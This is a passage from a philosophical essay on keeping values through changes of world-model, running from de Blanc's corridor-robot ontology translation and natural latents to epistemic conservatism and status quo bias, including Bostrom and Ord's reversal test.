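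Colthurst also thought that the robot would seldom need to search for a map, because the evidence that overturns an old model usually suggests how to translate it. Special relativity put a limit on velocities, but it also gave physicists a rule for combining them. If the corridor robot finds a line on the floor that divides its old second cell in two, the new second and third cells are both parts of the old one, and a goal of standing in the old cell should become 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. If it learns instead that builders have added a cell beyond the right-hand wall, its old right end is now the fourth cell. De Blanc's formula gives the same answer in both cases because it depends only on the two models, not on how the robot got from one to the other.

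Economists who study growing awareness also distinguish between kinds of discovery. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) discusses reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013. Under this principle, someone who becomes aware of new possibilities should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. That makes sense when she adds new states, and *Unforeseen Evidence* treats finer divisions of old states separately. The middle cell of the five-cell corridor overlaps two of the old cells, so the change is neither an addition nor a finer division. The principle doesn't justify keeping one's values either, because one of its key axioms, as *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) points out, is that preferences about risk stay the same as awareness grows.

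### When several maps fit

De Blanc's program found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change can improve, though better pairs may exist. He kept the best result from ten runs, but an eleventh might have found a better one. A robot that stopped after one run might have ended up with different values only because its search started in a different place. More computing can largely solve this problem for a corridor this small, but De Blanc acknowledges that his method isn't practical for large models.

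More computing doesn't help when several maps are equally good. Suppose a circular corridor has four cells and no landmarks, and the robot wants to return to the cell where it started. Matching every cell to itself gives a mismatch of zero, but so does matching every cell to the next cell around the corridor. A map with the smallest possible mismatch can therefore send the robot to the wrong cell. De Blanc's requirement that labels be irrelevant makes this unavoidable, because only a label distinguishes the starting cell from the rest.

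Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, met the same difficulty when they trained simulated agents to imitate an expert with a different body. Their method compares the distances between the expert's states with those between the agent's. They prove that under certain conditions it recovers the best behaviour, but only up to distance-preserving changes such as rotation or reflection, so the agent may learn a mirror image of the expert's behaviour and run the wrong way. In practice, they find the right behaviour by running the method from different random starting points, which works only if someone can recognise it.

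### When the models have little in common

De Blanc expects the two models to be similar because both describe the same reality, but this reason is weaker than it looks. A medieval physician and a modern one could explain the same fever differently, one by humours and the other by bacteria.

His formula can fail in such cases. Suppose the robot's sensor can also report a door, and its old model contains no doors. If the new model includes a door, the old model assigns zero probability to seeing it under every possible φ. Every total is then infinite, so the search cannot compare them. But seeing something the old model ruled out is the kind of experience that makes an agent replace its model.

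The designers could fix this by giving everything the robot might see a tiny probability in the old model. But suppose the door leads to a garden. The map can only represent the garden as a mixture of the four corridor cells, so the garden's value will be an average of theirs. The robot can therefore never discover anything better than the best cell it already knew.

The procedure also cannot return the result that a goal has no counterpart in the new model. In the discussion of *Which values are stable under ontology shifts*, one commenter compares a believer who learns that there is no God to a child who learns that there is no cake, and says that both keep their values and find the world worse than they had thought. Another imagines a robot that cares only about conscious pleasure and learns that nothing in its universe is conscious. On the first commenter's view, everything in that universe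 is worthless to the robot. De Blanc's procedure would instead match pleasure to whatever in the new model behaves most like it did in the old one, and the robot would pursue that.

Some researchers therefore want a test for whether a translation exists. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (2019) calls two decision problems "alignable" only if a structure-preserving map reduces one to the other. But the definition depends on which actions are best in each problem, and de Blanc's robot doesn't know which actions are best in the new corridor.

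*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) argues that ontology identification involves several problems that need different solutions. An old term may reduce neatly to new ones, many different arrangements could count as the old thing, or the old and new concepts may not correspond at all. Stuart Armstrong draws a similar contrast in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). A car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but after an extreme change of ontology it may be unclear what to do. In the hardest cases, no small mismatch is available, and there is little reason to follow the advice to choose the smallest one.

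### Goals that translate themselves

Later work has looked for concepts guaranteed to survive a change of model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, given only that Bob's fully explains the connection between the two parts.

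They answer that her variable must meet two conditions. The two parts must be independent of each other once she knows its value, and each part alone must be enough to determine that value. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both, because two distant portions of the gas have nothing else in common and a thermometer in either one can measure it. Any full explanation of what the portions share must therefore include the temperature. Bob might explain the connection by describing one portion in complete detail, so his explanation is sure to contain Alice's variable only if he could work it out from that portion alone.

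This helps the robot with the thermostat. If its programmers express its goal in terms of temperature, the goal can still apply when the robot's new model has no atoms. But such variables don't always exist, and the guarantee requires the two models to make the same predictions. The four-cell and five-cell models don't, because getting from end to end takes three steps in one and four in the other.

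*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which covers models with many concepts at once. If both models organise their information perfectly by the theory's standard, each concept and the more general ones above it determine their counterparts in the other model. Otherwise the match may be looser. *Research directions in condensation* gives the example of a random walk, in which something moves up or down by chance at every step. Two models record its position at different moments, so no record in one corresponds exactly to a record in the other, but a few records in one are enough to estimate each record in the other. The corridor's middle cell is a similar case, but knowing which old concepts a new one depends on doesn't tell the robot how to divide the value between them.

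*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* tries to avoid translation by defining rewards in terms of what the agent would observe if it took various actions, rather than the states of a particular model. Such a reward has a meaning in every ontology, but the agent cannot value two states differently if no experiment could tell them apart.

This works well for the right end of the corridor. The robot's goal could be to stand where it sees the right end, which is one cell however long the corridor is. For the second cell, its designers might write "where one step left brings the left end into view" or "where two steps right bring the right end into view". Both describe the same cell in the four-cell corridor, but in the five-cell corridor the first describes the second cell and the other describes the middle one. To choose between them, the designers would have to remember why they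 wanted the robot in the second cell.

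## A commitment whose reasons have been forgotten

People also forget why they wanted something. Suppose Helen gave up meat at nineteen and, at fifty-five, still believes that eating it is wrong. One evening a guest asks her why, and she can't remember. It may have been a book, a visit to a farm, or a quarrel with her father. Nobody has shown her that she is mistaken, but she no longer has a reason to give.

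Epistemic conservatives (the name has nothing to do with politics) think that a person who has forgotten her reasons for a view may keep it until she has a reason against it. They mostly write about beliefs on matters of fact. If their arguments also work for values, they would supply the reason to prefer small changes that Quine's maxim has lacked. If already holding a value counts in its favour, someone who gives up three values when giving up one would be enough loses two that she had some reason to keep.

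### Sklar, Harman and Chisholm

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, Hamid Vahid separates three theses that philosophers have defended under much the same name.

- Lawrence Sklar held that a person may keep a hypothesis after she learns of a rival that the evidence supports equally well.
- Gilbert Harman held that a person may go on believing something as long as she has no special reason to stop.
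- Roderick Chisholm held that believing something already gives it a little support, unless it contradicts her other beliefs.

Sklar's thesis would help Helen if her guest described a moral outlook that allowed meat and was as good as hers. Harman's thesis fits her case because she has forgotten her reasons. Chisholm's thesis would help her even if she had never had a reason, but Sklar rejected that thesis as too strong.

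Sklar argued that we always justify a belief by relying on other beliefs that nobody is questioning at the time. Two people who rely on different background beliefs can then each have a justified system, though the systems contradict each other. Sklar's rule for choosing between such systems was that a person should use the one she already has. Vahid asks what supports the background beliefs. Sklar can't answer that she holds them, since he rejects Chisholm's thesis. If he answers that they fit together, Vahid thinks coherence does all the justifying and the rule is redundant. That seems too quick, because when two systems are equally coherent, coherence gives her no reason to use one rather than the other.

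Vahid has a better objection. If a rival hypothesis explains the evidence just as well, the believer may have misjudged the evidence, so she should become a little less confident, and much less confident if she then meets a third and a fourth. Marc Moffett replied that rivals of this kind are so common that we would have to be neutral about a great deal. Helen, for example, could find a thoughtful opponent on almost any moral question. But she can act on her view while holding it less firmly, so she doesn't have to choose between keeping it unchanged and having no view.

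Harman started from the fact that people forget their evidence. If they needed a reason to keep each belief, they would have to give up much of what they know, so he concluded that they need a reason only to give one up. Vahid suggests instead that a belief someone formed on good evidence may stay justified after she forgets the evidence, and that she has lost only the ability to show that it is justified. On this view, Helen's belief is justified if she had good reasons at nineteen, whether or not she can tell.

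McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, argues that it can be rational to keep a belief you should never have formed. Suppose you believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. This is false, and you got it from your six-year-old son, whom you had good reason to doubt, but you have long forgotten where you heard it. McGrath thinks it is still rational to keep the belief, because it now seems to you just like everything else you know about Roman history, and it would be arbitrary to drop it and keep the rest.

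Some philosophers would say that you are only blameless. In *Forget and Forgive*, Dogramaci proposes approaching forgotten evidence by asking what purpose such evaluations serve. That helps with Helen, because her forgotten reasons hardly matter if her guest is deciding whether to criticise her for keeping her commitment, but they matter a great deal if he is deciding whether to give up meat on her word.

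The usual argument for Chisholm's thesis begins with Neurath's point that we can't start from nothing. We have to rely on beliefs we already hold, including beliefs about which methods are reliable. If these beliefs had no support, they couldn't support anything else, so merely holding them must give them some support.

Critics object that the thesis makes support too easy to get. Suppose a detective has equally good evidence against two suspects. She should suspend judgement, but under Chisholm's thesis she could make it reasonable to accuse one of them by starting to believe that he did it. Someone with fairly good evidence for a claim could also gain more support for it just by coming to believe it. Kevin McCain answers this second objection by arguing that more evidence doesn't always mean more support, as when someone buys another copy of the same newspaper, but this doesn't resolve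 the detective case.

Roger White, not to be confused with Morton White, thinks the argument also leads to dogmatism. If I have to judge everything by my present beliefs, any change of mind would, by those beliefs, take me from truth to error, so I should avoid people who might persuade me. Hardly anyone would accept that advice about history, but people sometimes follow it about values, for instance when they keep their children away from unbelievers.

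### India and the coin

In 1994 David Christensen compared two beliefs for which he could cite no grounds. He believed that India had more people than the United States, but he had forgotten where he learned it. He then imagined flipping a coin that landed out of sight and deciding to believe that it had come up tails. Only the belief about India is reasonable to keep, and a principle that favours beliefs simply because someone holds them can't explain the difference.

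Christensen's explanation was that other beliefs support the one about India. He believed that he had learned it from a reliable source, and that his family had often talked about both countries without anyone contradicting him. He had no such beliefs about the coin.

He also denied that conservatism follows from holism, the view behind Quine's web of belief, on which a person judges every belief by what she already thinks. In the India case, a holist can say that Christensen's other beliefs support his belief about India without adding that the belief supports itself. So a holist need not see any merit in keeping a belief just because she already holds it.

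Vahid replies that neither case involves forgotten evidence. In the coin case, there was never any evidence to forget. In the India case, Christensen has forgotten only who told him, and he still knows that someone reliable did. Vahid rightly concludes that the two cases don't refute Harman, but the coin case still counts against Chisholm, whose thesis doesn't require that the believer ever had evidence.

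McCain tries to save conservatism from such cases by adding conditions. In his version, someone who holds a coherent belief may keep it until it is defeated. It is defeated if she has better reasons for the opposite belief, or if her reasons on both sides are equally good and the opposite belief fits the rest of what she believes at least as well. The second condition defeats the belief about the coin, since heads fits everything else she believes just as well as tails. Vahid objects that evidence and coherence now decide whether she may keep a belief, and that the mere fact that she holds it contributes very little.

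In McCain's version, someone checking how well a belief fits with her others may not count any belief that directly depends on it for its justification. After thirty-six years, Helen also objects to leather, fishing and zoos. If she objects to them only because she thinks eating meat is wrong, these views give that belief no support. Minimal mutilation does count them, because giving up the belief about meat would mean changing them too.

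### The cost of thinking again

Helen believes that eating meat is wrong and has a policy of not eating it. Practical arguments for stability support the policy much better than the belief. She may save time if she stops asking whether eating meat is wrong, but saving time isn't evidence either way. Vahid makes the same objection to arguments for conservatism that appeal to saving mental effort.

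In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman explains why people benefit from sticking to plans. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to settle some questions in advance. People also build other plans around the ones they have made. Suppose a man has decided to go to the theatre instead of a concert, then finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he started over, he might choose the concert. But he would have to look up the programme, find out how to get there, and perhaps ring the friend he is meeting afterwards. The gain may not be worth the trouble, in which case he does better not to reconsider.

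People rarely work this out case by case. They rely on habits, and Bratman thinks it is reasonable to follow a habit that serves a person's aims well enough in the long run. But he also thinks that if it is obvious to the man that changing his plan would be worth the trouble, the man has to reconsider, unless he has reason to distrust his own judgement.

This argument gives Helen a good reason not to reopen the question at every meal, but a poor reason never to reopen it, because the time spent reconsidering matters less the longer a commitment will last. The theatre lasts one evening, so an hour of reconsideration could use up most of what it might gain. Helen may have another thirty years of meals ahead of her. If she is wrong to refuse meat, or wrong in another way, say because her reasons would also rule out milk, an afternoon's thought is short compared with the years of mistaken choices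 it could prevent.

In *Dynamic Conservatism* (2016), Abelard Podgorski builds a theory on this kind of default. He holds that nobody has to reconsider a question without a special reason, such as the question becoming important or the evidence getting better, and he drops the claim that believing something supports it. On this view, Helen did nothing irrational before the guest spoke. But Podgorski admits that his view doesn't endorse someone who reconsiders and then reaffirms her belief without any information about how she came by it. So it no longer defends Helen once she has taken the guest's question seriously.

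Bratman's later work gives her a little more. He explains in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* that to value something is, in the basic case, to have a policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. He thinks that even when someone reconsiders a policy, there is a presumption in its favour, as long as she doesn't distrust how she formed it. This presumption puts the burden of proof on the challenger, but it doesn't add a new reason for the policy. If it did, people could create reasons for anything just by deciding to do it. Treating the presumption as a new reason would be the same mistake as the detective counting her belief in her case as evidence for it.

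A present preference normally overrides the presumption, but Bratman makes an exception for temptation. Suppose a man has a policy of one glass of wine at dinner so that he can work afterwards. Every evening, when someone offers a second glass, he would rather have it just this once. If he knows that he would regret drinking it and be glad to have refused, it may be rational to keep to his policy. Helen could answer a sudden craving for bacon in the same way. But her guest has asked whether she would have anything to regret, not tempted her, and she can't answer his question by predicting that she would feel bad.

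### What her younger self knew

A commitment can also save work by preserving the result of earlier thinking. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy, and the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes decisions about the future as a way for a person to divide deliberation over time. Someone who has made a decision has a reason to follow it without weighing everything again, though other considerations can defeat that reason. On this view, Helen at fifty-five can rely on the thinking she did at nineteen.

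Whether she should depends on how good the earlier thinking was. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, gives the example of someone who once heard from a famous biologist that frogs have three livers and has forgotten the conversation. If she generally forms beliefs about anatomy from good evidence, her belief is evidence that she once had evidence for it. This is the best case for giving some weight to the fact that one already believes something. It also agrees with Christensen, because the weight comes from her track record.

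A track record is harder to establish for values. Helen has often checked her memory for facts against books and maps, so she knows roughly how far to trust it. She can check her old moral judgements only against her present ones, which mostly grew out of the old ones. She may still know something useful about her past self, for example, that she never took up causes to please her friends, or that as a teenager she joined a new cause every month.

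Moral reasons are also usually easier to find again. Someone who has forgotten the evidence about frogs would have to ask a zoologist or dissect a frog. Helen can ask herself what might be wrong with eating meat, and she will quickly think of the suffering of pigs. If she thinks carefully and finds nothing, that counts against the commitment. But if she gave up meat after a summer job in a slaughterhouse, she may have understood something there that she can't recover by thinking. Even after forgetting her reasons, she has a stronger case for keeping a commitment that came from such an experience than one that came from an argument she could reconstruct.

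Schwarz also argues that a person shouldn't always match her beliefs to the evidence she has left. Suppose you find a lump in your neck that could be cancer or a harmless cyst. In principle, someone could make a hundred copies of you, identical except that all their lumps are harmless. Afterwards, your evidence wouldn't tell you which of these people you were. If you followed it, you would conclude that you were probably a copy with a harmless lump. Schwarz thinks you should keep the beliefs you had before the copying, and notes that philosophers sometimes call the principle behind this "minimal mutilation".

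His principle is narrower than Quine's maxim. It is roughly that you shouldn't change a belief because of news you reasonably considered irrelevant to it beforehand. A version of it seems right for values. If Helen dropped every commitment she could no longer defend, she could escape an inconvenient one by burning her diaries and waiting to forget her reasons. She would have considered burning them irrelevant to whether eating meat is wrong, so losing her reasons shouldn't by itself change her mind.

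### When other people rely on it

Bratman points out that people make plans more readily with someone who doesn't keep changing hers. If you often reconsider lunch plans, your friends will stop going out of their way to meet you. Helen's husband may have learned to cook without meat for her sake, and a local animal charity may count on her to run its stall.

These are reasons for her to give notice before she changes, and sometimes not to change at all, but they support her conduct rather than the value behind it. She could decide that meat is harmless and still eat her husband's lentils. Reliance also supports bad commitments as well as good ones. The brothers of the man with the code of honour rely on him to join the feud. He may owe them an explanation if he stops, but their reliance doesn't oblige him to kill anyone.

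### If there are no moral facts

So far we have treated Helen's belief as one she could get wrong. If there are moral facts, so that eating meat is wrong or permissible whatever she thinks, her forgotten reasons work like forgotten evidence. How she came to refuse meat matters, because only some ways of forming a moral belief make it likely to be true.

Suppose instead that there are no such facts. Many of her values would still depend on others. If she refuses meat because she cares about suffering, she can ask whether refusing it prevents any. But her concern about suffering may be basic, with no support except that she already has it. Chisholm's thesis looks much more attractive for a value like that than it did for the coin. She has no reason to give up the value unless another of her values counts against it, and she has no neutral position from which to demand more support for it.

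*Conservatism, Basic Beliefs, and the Diachronic and Social Nature of Epistemic Justification* defends a similar view about beliefs. It supports conservatism for basic beliefs only, on the ground that people hold and correct their beliefs together over time. If that is the right defence, it should favour a basic value that people have openly criticised for generations over one that nobody has been allowed to question.

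Daniel Coren objected that nobody can test Chisholm's thesis, because human beings can't have a belief with no supporting reasons. He couldn't imagine simply believing, after hypnosis or a bang on the head, that the number of stars is prime. This objection has little force for values, whatever its merits for beliefs, because people often care about a place or a piece of music and can't say why.

If there are no moral facts, conservatism protects a value only until it changes. Suppose Helen wakes up tomorrow caring intensely about old buildings and no longer caring about animals. Her concern for animals gives her a reason to avoid that change today, but once it has happened, her concern for old buildings will give her an equally good reason not to change back. Because conservatism always favours her current values, she can't use it to judge that she has lost anything.

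Another of Christensen's examples helps show which view of values a person holds. An amateur who knows a lot about fish meets an expert at a party. The amateur has a machine that finds a point on which they disagree and replaces his belief with hers. Christensen thinks that he should switch it on, and that conservatism wrongly favours his own beliefs because they are his. McGrath replies that using the machine can be sensible, just as asking the expert a question is, even though the amateur has no reason yet to doubt any particular belief about fish.

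Now suppose the machine copies moral views from a much-admired philosopher. Most people would hesitate. If Helen hesitates only because she doubts that the philosopher knows better, she is treating her values as beliefs that could be mistaken, and she should care where they came from. If she would refuse no matter how wise the philosopher was, she is treating them as hers to keep.

### A conviction from a hypnotist

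Christensen knew he had no reason to believe the coin had landed tails. The closest parallel for values is someone who discovers he never had a reason for a value he holds. Suppose Martin went to a hypnotist twenty years ago to stop smoking. The hypnotist, who campaigned against eating meat, also planted in him the conviction that it is wrong. Martin has forgotten the visit and now feels exactly as Helen does.

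As long as Martin suspects nothing, he resembles the person who learned about Hannibal from a six-year-old, and McGrath's argument suggests that he may keep his conviction. Then he finds the hypnotist's notes. McGrath holds that evidence of a bad origin removes the presumption in favour of a belief without showing that the belief is false. Bratman's presumption in favour of earlier policies no longer applies either, since Martin now has good reason to distrust how he formed this one. So he should consider the question afresh rather than keep the conviction out of habit or conclude that meat is fine. If he decides that farming is cruel, he can go on refusing meat for that reason.

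Martin will find it hard to look at his commitment afresh, because the hypnotist also gave him the feelings he will judge it by. Morton White counted feelings of obligation as evidence, but Martin's disgust at a steak is evidence only of what the hypnotist did. He would do better to consider what he thought before the visit, or to talk to people who have never met the hypnotist.

If there are no moral facts and the conviction is basic, it is harder to say what is wrong with it. Martin didn't choose the upbringing that gave him his other values either. One test is whether a person keeps a value after learning where it came from. A father who learns that he loves his children because evolution favoured loving parents will almost certainly go on loving them. Martin's conviction may fade once he has read the notes.

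But it may not fade. Someone who thinks that holding a basic value is all the support it can have must then accept that the hypnotist's value is as well supported as Martin's love for his children. To deny this, she has to point to something else, such as his wish to make up his own mind, or the fact that much more of what he cares about involves his children than the hypnotist's cause. In that case his other values settle the matter, much as Christensen's other beliefs settled what he should think about India.

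## New Coke and cognitive enhancement: is preferring the status quo a mistake?

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter version, New Coke, which had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers rebelled. Nebel (2015) explains in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that they objected to losing the old drink and didn't dislike the new taste. The company later brought back the original as Coca-Cola Classic, and it sold well.

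Nebel defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the present one. A good sign of this bias is that someone would lose the preference if she learned that the state of affairs was not the status quo. Many economists and philosophers think such preferences are always irrational. If they are right, minimal mutilation has a serious problem, because anyone who follows it favors her present values because they are present.

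### Choosing what is already there

The American economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser first demonstrated status quo bias in 1988, in experiments that gave people different versions of the same imaginary decision. In one question, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) quote in *The Reversal Test*, you inherit money from a great-uncle and can invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In another version, much of the money is already invested in the moderate-risk company, and moving it would cost almost nothing in tax and commission.

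They tested 24 options in questions like this. People chose 17 of them most often when the option was the status quo, less often when no option was, and least often when a different option was. For 14 options, the difference in how often people chose the option as the status quo and as an alternative to it was statistically significant.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions. They calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it found for these questions. They recruited 311 Americans online to answer two of the questions and, a year later, another 316 to answer all four. Participants saw each question either in a neutral version or with one of its four options presented as the status quo.

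Each odds ratio in the table is the odds of choosing an option when it was the status quo divided by the odds of choosing it when it was a change.

| Decision | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Dividing a budget between car safety and road safety | 2.5 or more |
| Choosing among jobs at four colleges | 1.8 to 4.9 |
| Investing an inheritance | 1.7 to 3.2 |
| Choosing the colour of a new car | no consistent effect |

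Not every difference in the middle two rows was statistically significant, but the overall pattern was clear except for the car. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found the bias for all four car colours, but in the replication no colour showed a significant bias in the first round, and only tan and red did in the second.

People behave similarly outside experiments. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable power than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable power, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their unreliable service, and only 5.8% wanted to pay for the better one.

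These results show that people favour what they have, but not that doing so is always a mistake. A household used to power cuts may already own a gas stove and plenty of candles, so further cuts may matter less to it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people choosing a job may have imagined the trouble of moving house, whereas changing the colour of a car costs nothing and has a predictable result. People may also reasonably assume that whoever set the present safety budget had some reason for it. Many people likewise assume that there is some reason for the values they inherited.

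In another experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a large bar of chocolate for filling in a questionnaire, then offered to swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord don't count this as a clear case of bias, because the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which isn't irrational. They use "bias" only for mistakes, and are mainly interested in mistakes about whether a change would make the world better.

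### If more intelligence would be bad, would less be good?

Suppose scientists develop a safe and cheap way to make people more intelligent. Many people expect the results to be bad, because smarter people might get bored more quickly, compete more fiercely or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord suspect that status quo bias causes much of this opposition, and they propose a check called the reversal test.

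They ask the objector whether it would be good to make people slightly less intelligent. An objector who says no, as almost everyone does, believes that our present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. But intelligence can take a wide range of values, and very few of these are likely to be local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were one. The objector therefore has to explain why it is, and if he can't, we have reason to suspect him of status quo bias.

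An objector can pass the test by favouring a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement partly because he thinks it gives parents too much control over their children. He also seems to think that parents already have too much control, so he isn't defending the present level. The US President's Council on Bioethics did less well. After listing its worries about longer lives, it considered whether we should undo some of the past century's gains in life expectancy. It said it wouldn't favour this and that the present average wasn't ideal either, but it didn't pursue the question further.

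Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to explain why the present level of intelligence might be worth keeping.

Evolution may have set our current level of intelligence. Evolution explains the size of the human heart relative to the body well, since natural selection would have removed hearts that were much too large or small. But our ancestors didn't need to read or do algebra. A larger brain also needed more food when food was scarce and made birth more dangerous, and these problems matter less now. Some useful combinations of genes may never have arisen, and natural selection favours whatever helps people to reproduce, which may not make them happy.

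The United States might reasonably keep its customary units even if the metric system is better, because the work of switching may outweigh the benefits. Cognitive enhancement would also take work, since schools would have to rewrite their curricula for cleverer children. But this work would be needed only once, while the benefits would last, and schools rewrite their curricula anyway.

One objection to cognitive enhancement is that it may be too risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that it may also turn out much better than anyone expects, and that cleverer people could protect us from other dangers, such as pandemics. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our small-brained relatives, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry, music or science.

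Finally, some philosophers think we should benefit only people who exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, we have no duty to create cleverer people just because their lives would be better. Someone who became vastly more intelligent might also no longer be the same person. Bostrom and Ord answer that cleverer children could also benefit people alive today. They add that growing up changes children profoundly, yet nobody thinks it is bad for them.

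These replies are good, but the argument from coincidence has a limit. Suppose a cook has been tasting a soup and adding salt a pinch at a time. She says that either more salt or less would make it worse. She is probably right, because she stopped when it tasted best. It is suspicious that the current amount happens to be the best one only if nobody has been adjusting it, or if it has been adjusted towards something else, as happens in evolution.

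In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way to meet the burden of proof. He also doubts their story about a tribe of *Australopithecus*. With our intelligence, the tribe would probably have lived longer, but he sees no good reason to think they would have been happier.

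### Poison in the water supply

Bostrom and Ord have a second test, for objectors who appeal to transition costs or risk. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply, nobody can remove it, and it will cause everyone mild brain damage. Doctors have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it.

Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will gradually become more intelligent than they have ever been. Putting more poison in the water to prevent this seems absurd. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, Bostrom and Ord argue, it would have been good to use the therapy even if the water had never been poisoned. They call this the double reversal test.

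In the story, keeping the present level of intelligence conflicts with leaving things alone, though either could count as preserving the status quo. People have to act to keep their level of intelligence when the poison arrives, and they would have to act again to stop that level from rising when the poison disappears. Since the rise brings its own transition costs and risks, anyone who would let it happen has already taken these into account.

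The test doesn't favour every change. If something threatened to make everyone four inches shorter, we might take growth hormone to keep our current height, since our doors, cars and clothes fit us. If the threat then passed, we might well stop taking it rather than grow taller.

One weakness of the test is that people may refuse to poison the water because they dislike doing harm or prefer not to interfere. Bostrom and Ord grant that the difference between doing and allowing may matter morally, but they are asking only about consequences. Still, psychologists have suggested that a preference for leaving things alone is one cause of status quo bias. If that preference also explains why people would let their intelligence rise, their answer still reflects the bias the test is supposed to remove.

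### Can the bias be rational?

Nebel defends status quo bias in some cases. He first argues against theorists, including many economists, who say that no preference is irrational in itself. They can criticise a preference only on other grounds, such as being uninformed or arbitrary. But people often favour the status quo when they know just as much about the alternatives, so more information wouldn't change their minds.

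Nebel examines the charge of arbitrariness by imagining a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right. The genie will turn the road signs round, give every driver vivid memories of driving on the right, and make sure the change causes no extra accidents. Few people would think that Parliament still had a reason to prefer the left. Nebel agrees that preferring the left would be arbitrary, but only because nothing about driving on the left makes it worth keeping for its own sake. That is a judgement about the options themselves, which the theorists he criticises claim not to make.

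The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009), a socialist who opposed conservative politics, thought that existing things are sometimes worth keeping for their own sake, even when we could have something better. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". As Nebel states the principle, if a valuable thing exists, we have a reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something equally or more valuable. This reason can be outweighed, and it doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

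Cohen imagines someone destroying a fine statue to make a slightly better one. He thinks this treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty, when we should care about the statue itself. Nebel compares this to the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Even if the new children are just as good, Job has every reason to wish he still had the ones who died.

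Cohen also argued that people can value a thing because of their own connection with it, as he valued an old pencil eraser, and that we have to accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

If he is right, someone who opposes raising human intelligence can partly answer the reversal test by saying that existing ways of life are valuable and that a large enough change in either direction would damage them. She can therefore oppose both changes without believing that our present level is the best possible. But Nebel thinks her reason may be weaker than the reasons for the change. He also warns that people may use Cohen's principle as an excuse, and that it does not support preserving injustice or harm. The principle may not even cover New Coke, since the original drink was probably not valuable for its own sake, though some customers may have seen it as part of their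 culture.

### Two histories of one valuable thing

Our feelings about statues and children may come from something other than Cohen's principle, such as attachment or the belief that their age adds to their value. David O'Brien devised a test that better isolates the principle in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022), which Quigley (2024) discusses in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*.

We can imagine two possible histories of the universe, with no beginning or end, each containing the same valuable thing. In the first, the thing has always existed, until something destroys it at a certain moment. In the second, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, but only the first contains its destruction. To rule out self-interest, we can suppose that you live alongside the thing for your whole life in both histories, because it disappears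 just after you die in the first and appears just before you are born in the second. If you still think there is a reason to prefer the history without the destruction, your intuition supports Cohen.

Quigley accepts that some people will have this intuition, but doubts that it is strong enough to explain ordinary conservatism. Cohen thought that every sane person had some bias towards keeping valuable things. Being indifferent between the two histories doesn't seem insane in the way that being happy to swap your children for better ones does.

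Nebel's later paper *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021) raises further problems for the principle as Cohen stated it. A sandcastle may be beautiful, but nobody has a reason to preserve it for ever. If you have a pleasant sensation and could swap it for a slightly better one, you have no reason to keep the first. The principle also gives the wrong answer after a loss has happened. Nebel imagines that Cohen's own Oxford college, All Souls, turns itself into a Christian rock label. If the label has any value, Cohen's principle now gives us a reason to preserve it, but no reason to bring back the old college.

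Our feelings about statues and colleges also have less conservative explanations. In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass points out that consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. An old statue may then be worth more than a prettier new one, in which case keeping it is not a bias.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler instead based the reason on our attitudes. He held that if we value something worth valuing, we have a reason to preserve it. This explains why people may want the old college back, since they can still be attached to it. It also fits pleasant sensations, because we don't usually get attached to a particular one.

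Quigley develops this view and asks whether we should try to rid ourselves of such attachments, a question he thinks the others neglect. He thinks we shouldn't, because someone who is always ready to exchange what she has for something better will probably be miserable. A man should love his wife as she is, and not look for a woman with similar but slightly better qualities. But Quigley thinks people can also be too conservative and put up with too many defects in a relationship.

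### How much a pig's pain should count

The examples of bias so far have involved keeping drinks, statues or levels of intelligence. Both sides' arguments change when applied to keeping a value.

Suppose Daniel thinks that an hour of a pig's pain is a tenth as bad as an hour of similar pain in a human. A friend suggests counting it as a fifth. Daniel thinks a fifth would be sentimental and a twentieth would be callous. Under the reversal test, he has to explain why a tenth is right. He picked up his attitude to pigs from his parents, who ate pork, and it would be surprising if they had hit on exactly the right weight.

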